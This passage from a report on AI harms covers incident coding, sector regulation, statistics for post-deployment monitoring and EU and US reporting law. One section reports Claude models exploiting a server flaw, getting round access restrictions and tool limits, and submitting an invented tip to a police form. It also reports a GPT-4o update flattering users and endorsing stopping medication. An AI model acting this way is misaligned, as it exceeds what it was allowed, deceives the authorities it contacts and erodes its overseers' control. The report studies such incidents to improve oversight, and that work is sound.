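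The value of a human check therefore depends on how accurate the software is. If people kept the same override rates and had only two options, their checks would improve accuracy only when the advice was right less than about 58% of the time. Even such weak reviewers would have helped with MiDAS's automated fraud findings, nearly all of which were wrong. With very accurate software, they would add more errors than they removed. They might still reduce harm if the errors they removed were worse than the ones they added. For example, rejecting a correct face match may lose the police a lead, but accepting a false one may put someone in jail.

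Incentives can also change behaviour. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice answered more questions than people without it, but got fewer right. They must have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the advice less and overrode it more often.

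Explanations seem to be a less dependable remedy. In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI system's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation made them only more confident. Types of support also differed in how well they helped people recover from wrong predictions, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

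Feedback may be rare in daily work. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people rely on a system more with every satisfactory use, while serious failures happen too seldom to correct this reliance. They present no new data, but the experiments with feedback make their suggestion plausible. A benefit official who sends a false debt notice may never learn of the mistake if the person pays. Hospital staff see what happens to their patients, although prompt treatment can hide whether an alert was right. If feedback matters as much at work as it did in the experiments, hospital staff should correct more errors than benefit officials do, but nobody seems to have tested this.

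### The five cases in the model of harm

Each of the five cases includes at least one comparison in which the system, or a mistake it had made, stayed roughly the same. The table gives the most useful comparison from each case.

| Case | Held fixed | What varied | Term that moved | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | One tuned version at nine Massachusetts hospitals | Emergency departments or intensive care | Chance of error | Strong for accuracy, but nobody measured harm |
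| Face recognition | The British algorithm and its threshold | The mix of people whom police search for | Chance of error | Strong for the test photographs, uncertain for real searches |
| Benefit decisions | A false fraud finding in Michigan | The fine set by state law | Severity | Certain for the money owed, unknown for other damage |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo's driving software, apart from updates | City streets or freeways with closed lanes | Probably chance of error and severity | Weak, because nobody has published a rate for closures |
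| Chatbots | The same answers | The user's vulnerability | Severity, as an AI model judged it | Weak, and the answers were not about self-harm |

Context changes the chance of error in the first two cases and probably in the taxi case, so it is wrong to attribute errors only to the software and only their consequences to context. The patients in intensive care made the sepsis model less accurate before any nurse had seen an alert. A company that quotes one error rate for all customers therefore leaves out part of the effect of context.

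None of these comparisons measures the chance that someone acts on an error, and a single case such as Robert Dillon's arrest is not enough to estimate it. The best estimates of this chance come from experiments with students and volunteers, who had much less at stake than a detective or a patient.

Full support for the claim would require data on harm per use for the same system in two contexts, and no case provides it. The Michigan fine comes closest, because the law changed the debt from each false finding by a known amount. In the other cases, the evidence shows that context changes accuracy or potential damage, but the effect on actual harm is inferred.

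### What 1,331 incidents involving children can show

A much larger set of cases seems to show directly how far the harm depends on context. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18, and classified each by the failure most directly involved.

They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to human, organisational and contextual deployment failures and 196 (15%) to model or other technical failures. Another 297 involved misuse, 228 of them malicious, and 59 involved privacy or data handling. They concluded that model testing alone cannot anticipate the most commonly reported harms.

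The result depends heavily on how incidents are categorized. The largest category, with 398 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms", which means using AI in ways that break expectations about safety, supervision or consent. Jiao and colleagues put Snapchat's chatbot in this category because it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Another researcher could reasonably call this a technical failure, since the software wrote the messages and had access to the registered age.

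At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a technical failure, but they could equally have coded it differently, since they say that the severity came from the response and that nobody had to confirm the alert before armed officers acted.

The deployment category also includes 146 incidents of "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", such as a chatbot that encourages a child to treat it as a close friend. A company usually makes that choice when it designs the product, so the next table counts these incidents as product failures. It then adds half of the norm violations to the product failures. The half is an invented figure, because the published counts do not show how many norm violations resemble the Snapchat case.

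| | As published | Misleading design counted as a product failure | Half of norm violations moved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual | 779 (59%) | 633 (48%) | 434 (33%) |
| Model or product | 196 (15%) | 342 (26%) | 541 (41%) |
| Misuse | 297 (22%) | 297 (22%) | 297 (22%) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 (4%) | 59 (4%) | 59 (4%) |

All three columns contain the same facts about the incidents, but the first suggests that the main problem is context and the last suggests that the main problem is the product. Raji and colleagues drew on one of the same public collections and kept only cases of technical failure, so comparing the two totals would mostly show how the researchers chose and sorted their cases.

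Disagreement between coders is a smaller problem than their agreement score suggests. Two coders who independently classified 150 incidents reached a chance-corrected score of 0.67 on failures, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. But the coders had the most trouble telling norm violations from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair belong to the same broad group, so those disagreements would not change the counts of 779 and 297.

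The sources matter more, because the OECD's automated monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents, or 86%, and often lists the same event more than once. Its news articles usually describe what a school or company did and seldom examine the model. The study also doesn't measure exposure or compare the incidents with uses that caused no incident, so it cannot show whether changing the context would have reduced the harm.

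Some incidents support the narrower point about testing models. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so checking its users' ages or wellbeing would not have protected them, and greater accuracy would have made the images more convincing. The app's makers could have prevented the harm by blocking such images, so the case involved both a product design failure and malicious use.

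A fairer coding scheme would list every contributing failure and record whether the harm would have happened without it. In the bag-of-chips case, either a better detector or a human check would probably have prevented the handcuffing. The totals would then add up to more than 100%, as they should when several people could each have prevented the same harm.

### What this means for rules that sort risk by sector

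Some laws sort AI systems by field. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists high-risk uses in particular domains, as Kempermann and colleagues note. CASMI's *AI Safety*, a workshop report from a research centre at Northwestern University, favours identifying harms separately in medicine, journalism and law. It argues that general terms such as fairness and transparency are nearly impossible to apply, whereas people in a profession know what harm looks like in their field.

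A system's sector is a useful first guide to how severe its harm could be, since courts, unlike music apps, can imprison people. The sector is also easy to identify before the system has harmed anyone. But differences within a sector can be large, as with hospital departments that used the same sepsis model, or Allegheny County's use of predictions about families both for investigations and for offers of help. A single rule for all child welfare software would be too strict for offers of help or too lenient for investigations.

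Regulators could use the sector to decide which systems need a closer look, and then ask three questions about what happens after an error: whether the organisation can impose a penalty before an independent review, whether the people checking the output find out when they were wrong, and whether the affected person can go elsewhere. These questions would distinguish a program that suggests which benefit applications to review from one that issues debts, even if both belong to the same agency. Answering them would take more work than naming a sector, and companies would have an incentive to overstate their human checks.

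Sector rules are least suited to general-purpose chatbots and to models that many companies share. The same chatbot may help one person with homework and advise another about medication, so its sector depends on what the user types. Companies in different sectors can also fail the same person without anyone noticing. Toups and colleagues point out that an employer or bank usually cannot see whether others have turned down the same person, and that no single company is responsible for preventing a failure they all share. To find the people whom every product fails, a regulator would have to test the products together on the same people.

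## What continuous monitoring after deployment requires

A sepsis model that works well when a hospital installs it may work badly two years later, because the patients, the laboratory equipment and the software can all change. Monitoring after deployment means measuring a system and its effects repeatedly while people use it. It also requires someone to decide in advance which results would be bad enough to act on, and someone with the authority to switch the system off.

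### What there is to monitor

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 for the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). The workshops drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories. The hospital questions in this table are invented examples.

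| Category | What a hospital with a sepsis model might ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are as many alerts correct as last year? |
| Operational | Do laboratory results reach the model on time? |
| Human factors | Do nurses read the alerts and act on them? |
| Security | Could an outsider change the data or the scores? |
| Compliance | Do staff use the model only as the law and its approval allow? |
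| Large-scale impacts | Is wider use of antibiotics making infections harder to treat? |

Workshop participants gave relatively more attention to human factors than the papers did, and the papers gave more to security. Researchers may therefore be neglecting a problem that people who run these systems find pressing. The report records experts' concerns, though, and does not measure how common each problem is.

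Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, because there are very few trusted standards. True outcomes become known late or never, logs are scattered across computer systems, and monitoring can invade privacy. It also costs money and requires experts who are hard to hire. Companies have little incentive to publish what they find.

There is less evidence on what hospitals routinely check than on the models themselves. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites research in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. This figure does not show how many of those plans are followed or how many hospitals do their own checks. The large studies of Epic's sepsis model show what a research team can measure, which may be far more than an ordinary hospital checks each month.

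### Systems, logs and true outcomes

Continuous monitoring starts with a list of the systems in use and a named owner for each. Making the list can be difficult. One workshop participant described the problem of "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on employees' personal devices. The list also has to cover every use of a system's output. An owner who watched only the Dutch benefits office's reviews, for example, would have missed the fraud investigations that used the same risk scores.

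For each use, the organisation then needs to log the inputs, the software version, the threshold, the output and what staff did next. Staff responses are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can estimate the chance that someone acts on an error. None of the five cases measured this factor in the simple model of harm. In a hospital, the scores, the nurses' responses and the antibiotic orders may be stored in three different systems, so someone has to link them by patient and time.

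Monitoring also requires data on true outcomes. A reviewer can read the records of a random sample of flagged patients and judge whether each alert was correct, ideally without seeing the score. The sample has to be random because alerts that staff complained about are more likely to be wrong than the rest.

Reviewing alerts reveals false alarms but not missed cases. To find missed cases, someone has to read the records of patients the model did not flag, and nearly all of those records will be uneventful. If 1.8% of patients have sepsis and the model catches 60% of cases, which are roughly MetroHealth's rates, a review of 500 unflagged patients would find about four missed cases. Four cases are enough to show that misses occur, but far too few to show whether they have become more common.

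Some drift can be detected without outcome data. If a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, or the average patient becomes much older, the model's inputs change on the same day. A daily count of alerts would have shown the jump in alerts across 24 hospitals at the start of the pandemic. Drift in how inputs relate to outcomes is harder to detect. For example, a new treatment might make a once-dangerous blood result harmless, and the model would keep raising alerts about it until someone compared the alerts with patients' outcomes.

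### Control charts and alarm limits

The hospital needs a baseline before it can recognise a change. A good way to get one is to run the model for a few months and record its scores without showing them to staff, as the Massachusetts researchers did. The alerts then cannot affect the outcomes used to judge them.

Suppose 20% of alerts are correct during the baseline period, and staff then review a random 100 alerts every week. Even if nothing changes, the weekly figure will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

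√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A control chart plots each week's figure against the baseline, with limits conventionally set three standard deviations above and below it, here at 8% and 32%. A point outside these limits is a reason to investigate. The table compares the lower limit with two other rules by the average wait for an alarm, both when nothing has changed and when the share of correct alerts has fallen to 15%.

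| Rule for raising an alarm | Average wait if nothing has changed | Average wait after a fall to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One week below 8% | 69 years | 82 weeks |
| One week below 12% | 1.5 years | 6 weeks |
| Eight weeks in a row below 20% | 18 years | 14 weeks |

The conventional limit is good at catching a sudden collapse. If a broken data feed cut the share of correct alerts to 5%, there would be an 87% chance of an alarm in the first week. But the limit would take more than a year and a half, on average, to catch a moderate decline. The rule about eight weeks in a row detects that decline much sooner and still gives few false alarms.

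The 12% limit is the fastest of the three and would suit a hospital with only one chart. A hospital with 50 charts, covering several models and groups of patients, would get more than 30 false alarms a year from it, compared with about three from the eight-week rule. Frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue in the people who monitor the software.

Staff can also improve a monitored metric without helping patients. If managers reward a high share of correct alerts, the easiest way to increase that share is to raise the alert threshold, which means missing more cases. Workshop participants described this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Tracking the number of alerts alongside the share that are correct makes this easier to spot.

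### How many alerts to review

To compare two longer periods, the hospital has to decide how many alerts to review in each. A standard approximation is

alerts per period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct alerts before and after the change. The 7.85 reflects two choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (5% significance) and an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size (80% power).

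For a fall from 20% to 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 alerts per period. Detecting a fall to 10% would take only about 200 per period. If the baseline comes from so many past alerts that it is practically certain, about 470 new alerts are enough to detect the fall to 15%.

Small groups are much harder to monitor. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether alerts have become less reliable for a group of patients who account for 5% of them. It still needs 900 alerts from that group, so about 18,000 alerts must occur in each period. Staff can avoid most of the reading by checking every alert from the group and only a sample of the others, but they still have to wait for the alerts to occur. With about 500 alerts for every 10,000 patients, close to MetroHealth's rate, a hospital that sees 100,000 patients a year would wait more than three and a half years,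 and its software would probably have changed by then.

A system can pass tens of thousands of checks and still have rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 checks is about 5%, so a clean record of that length only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. In general, when no failures are found, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of checks. A rate of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for a music app, but it would mean 1,200 failures across the 12 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025.

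### Late outcomes and successful treatment

Some outcomes take years to arrive. Suppose a tribunal eventually overturns 20% of a benefit agency's debts. A quarter of those rulings come within six months, half within a year and all within two years. If the agency checks today, it will find that the tribunal has overturned 20% of debts from two years ago, 10% of those from last year and 5% of those from six months ago. Its decisions will seem to have improved, even though the eventual rate has not changed. The agency should compare debts at the same age, for example by counting only rulings within six months of each debt.

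Delayed outcomes can eventually be observed, but a harder problem occurs when people act on a prediction and prevent the predicted outcome. In a hypothetical example, a model raises alerts for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment.

| | Staff do not see the alerts | Staff see them and treat patients early |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment | 200 | 200 |
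| Cases that early treatment prevents | 0 | 50 |
| Recorded cases of sepsis | 200 | 150 |
| Alerts that look correct | 20% | 15% |

Because the alerts work, the share that are correct appears to fall from 20% to 15%, which is the kind of decline the control chart is supposed to catch. A hospital that switched the model off in response would stop preventing 50 cases for every 1,000 alerts. If it instead retrained the model on these records, those 50 patients would be counted as low-risk, and the model might not flag similar patients in future.

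The most reliable way to tell success from decline is to keep hiding a random share of alerts from staff and compare those cases with the ones where staff see the alert. By the formula above, this would take about 900 hidden alerts. About 180 of those patients would develop sepsis, and early treatment could have spared 45 of them. Hiding alerts was easier to justify in the MetroHealth trial, when nobody knew whether they helped, than it would be once there was good evidence that they do.

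Other methods are safer but less conclusive. A hospital can introduce the alerts in one ward at a time and compare wards. It can also check whether the decline appears among alerts that staff ignored, since treatment cannot have changed those outcomes. But staff may ignore alerts because the patients look well, which would bias this comparison. Counting deaths and serious complications among all patients, flagged or not, helps show whether the model and the staff together benefit patients.

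### From an alarm to a rollback

Workshop participants complained that it was often unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". An alarm on a chart does not identify its cause, which could be a broken data feed, different patients, a software update or successful treatment. The owner needs a deadline for finding the cause and a default action if the deadline passes.

The response to a problem found by monitoring should depend on the possible harm. If a sepsis model's performance declines gradually, an investigation within a week or two may be enough. One wrongful arrest from a police face search is reason to stop and review the procedure, because waiting for a statistically significant number would mean more people are wrongfully arrested. It also helps to decide in advance who can overrule a safety measure, such as the stricter face search threshold that British police chiefs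 soon abandoned.

A rollback can mean returning to an earlier version, choosing a stricter threshold, adding a human check or switching the system off. Each can do damage. If nurses rely on sepsis alerts, switching the alerts off without restoring the old manual checks could leave patients worse off than they were before the hospital bought the model. Staff therefore need to practise the fallback while the system still works.

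Changing the software also does not help people it has already harmed. The logs should let an organisation find everyone affected by a faulty version and reopen their cases without waiting for each person to appeal. In Australia, nobody did this, so the tribunal cancelled debts one at a time.

### Late detection at Anthropic

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Anthropic's Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact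 to be minimal and notified each agency.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives a precise timeline for one of these cases. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a tip form with an invented sighting of someone near the scene. The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable".

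Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit all forms, so an alarm that checked only for breaches of these rules might not have gone off. An alarm for anything the model sent to an outside website would have been more likely to catch the tip, but it would also have raised many false alarms.

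Anthropic had already been searching its records for more serious incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had reached real systems during a security test, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a far larger search, and the incidents it describes all occurred in tests built by the same partner.

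Reading a small random sample would probably not have uncovered these incidents. If ten of the 141,000 runs had involved a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 7% chance of including one. Random samples are good for estimating how often common errors occur, such as false sepsis alerts, but to find rare and serious events, a company has to search all of its logs for specific warning signs.

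Monitoring also requires knowing what to look for, and one company's disclosure helped others with this. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly identified similar ones that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching and publishing the results, but the search came after the damage and depended on a competitor's announcement.

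### What European law requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires an AI system's provider, usually its developer, to follow a written plan for monitoring the system throughout its lifetime. The provider has to collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from the organisations that use the system. The duty excludes sensitive operational data from police forces, so a company that sells face recognition may learn little about what happened after its system found a match.

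Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker. An organisation using the system takes over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Once notified, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

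The start date moved in July 2026, when an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that most duties under Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems, now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems include those used in law enforcement and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog.

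The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are less clear because these articles are in a different chapter. The *Article 73* page of the online guide artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026. In practice the delay probably postpones both, since they apply only to high-risk systems, and Chapter III defines those systems and sets their standards.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out separate deadlines for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

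Reporting deadlines under laws like these generally start when the company becomes aware of an incident. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police nine days after it discovered the false tip. That would have met a 15-day deadline, because the 72 days before the discovery would not have counted. Weak monitoring therefore gives a company more time to report, so a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty such as Article 72 alongside it. The false tip would probably not have counted as a serious incident under the AI Act anyway, because it did no actual harm.

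### What American law requires

American rules for medical devices are older and depend mostly on injuries. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules cover only software that legally counts as a medical device. They also work better for a pump that breaks than for a prediction model that slowly gets worse, because a doctor who misses one case of sepsis may have no reason to suspect the software.

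State laws impose the main reporting duties for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting limit. It also requires safety protocols and regular audits, and creates an office to monitor incidents.

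Matias and Zhang support the New York law but think it covers the wrong things. The law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, which are weak indicators of what an agent can do once it has access to tools. They would judge risk by autonomy, tool use and deployment context. They also note that the developer of an openly available model cannot see what others do with it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

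The existing approach has merit because a developer can measure its computing power before release, and a fixed limit spares small companies from paperwork. Deployment context is harder to define in a statute and can change after the developer has filled in the forms. A state could use computing power to decide which developers must have safety plans, and ask organisations that deploy agents to report incidents whatever the model's size.

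### Reports from companies, staff and the public

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care, report incidents. They list seven design choices: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report is made.

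The goal shapes most of the other choices. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, so it works best when reports are voluntary and reporters don't risk a fine. One meant for accountability needs penalties and can't let companies choose what to disclose. Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both goals, and suggest building separate ones.

They also favour collecting reports from several groups, because each group sees different things. One study of aviation estimated that the federal regulator received reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Knowledge of an AI incident is likely to be more scattered than knowledge of a bird strike, since the developer, the organisation using the system and the person affected may each know only part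 of what happened.

The people affected are the group that existing systems most often leave out. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting their reports about a particular system, analysing them together and deciding in advance what pattern would lead to action. The American vaccine reporting system already works this way. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but health officials investigate if reports become much more frequent than the condition's normal rate would explain.

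User complaints on social media have served as informal monitoring for ChatGPT. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained online that the chatbot had begun to agree with conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues say social media worked here because the problem affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A dull fault that affects only a few people could go unnoticed for years. In one of their examples, a hospital might learn from its clinicians that software for writing medical notes makes errors when patients have to take medicine on a schedule.

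Complaint rates are hard to compare across groups because some groups complain more readily than others. Suppose a bank's loan software draws complaints from 3% of applicants in one group and 1% in another. The software could still be treating both groups equally, but only if people in the first group were three times as likely to report a problem. An investigator can then ask whether a difference that large is plausible.

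| Design | Who reports | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports, as for driverless car crashes | Companies | Severe events with a clear definition | Harm that the company has not noticed |
| Confidential reports | Staff | Near misses and broken procedures | Harm that appears after the person has left |
| Pooled individual reports | People affected | Unexpected patterns in one system | Harm to people who do not know that AI was involved |

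Pooled reports would suit chatbots because people know when they are using one. They would have been less help to people wrongly matched in a police face search, who might not have known about the search unless the police had to tell them.

### Cost, privacy and who should do the work

Monitoring can take a lot of staff time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, checking 900 alerts takes 150 hours. Doing this four times a year takes about a third of one employee's time for a single model, not counting any work on missed cases or small groups. This workload may help explain why, in a survey cited by Williams and Scurrell, fewer than half of organisations monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Only 9% of small firms did.

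A language model could do much of the reading at low cost. However, models tend to share errors, so an AI reviewer may miss the mistakes made by the system it checks. A sensible compromise is for people to review a random sample of the AI reviewer's work, including cases it passed. An organisation can also save money by matching the monitoring to the possible harm, with close review for software that issues debts and little more than a complaints address for software that sorts office mail.

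Monitoring conflicts with privacy because conversations with a chatbot about suicide, where failures matter most, are also among the most private records a company can hold. Rao and colleagues note that the times and details in a record can identify someone even without a name. Some tools reduce this risk by summarising patterns across many conversations, but a summary can leave out a single exchange that harmed someone.

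Deleting logs quickly protects users, but it also destroys evidence. If Anthropic had kept its test logs for only 30 days, the record of the false tip would have disappeared in mid-August, six weeks before anyone found it. Test logs contain less personal information than customers' conversations, so a company can reasonably keep them longer. For sensitive records, it can limit access to a few reviewers and log whom they look up. Similarly, an agency that does not record people's ethnicity cannot easily check whether its software's error rates differ between ethnic groups.

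Williams and Scurrell argue that developers cannot close the gap in safety by evaluating themselves, because they profit from releasing products and their testers share the same blind spots. They point to aircraft certification, drug surveillance and financial auditing, where outsiders check companies' work. Organisations' own monitoring had found only 24 of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, which gives the argument some support, but that count probably leaves out most problems that organisations fixed quietly. Anthropic also found the false tip itself, and outsiders would have struggled to find it because they did not have the logs.

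No single party has everything that monitoring requires. A developer can compare its system across all its customers but seldom learns what happened to a patient or a suspect. A hospital or police force knows more about the outcomes of its own cases, but not about those elsewhere, and it may be reluctant to expose its mistakes. An independent body has the least reason to hide problems, but it also has the least access to data. Contracts and laws therefore need to state who supplies which data, and an outside auditor should be able to check the raw records as well as the company's summary.

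Sharing data would also let hospitals monitor small subgroups sooner. Twelve hospitals of the size described above would take less than four months to produce the 18,000 alerts needed to monitor a 5% subgroup, while one hospital alone would take more than three and a half years. They would also have to check each hospital's results separately, because the average could hide a failure at one of them.
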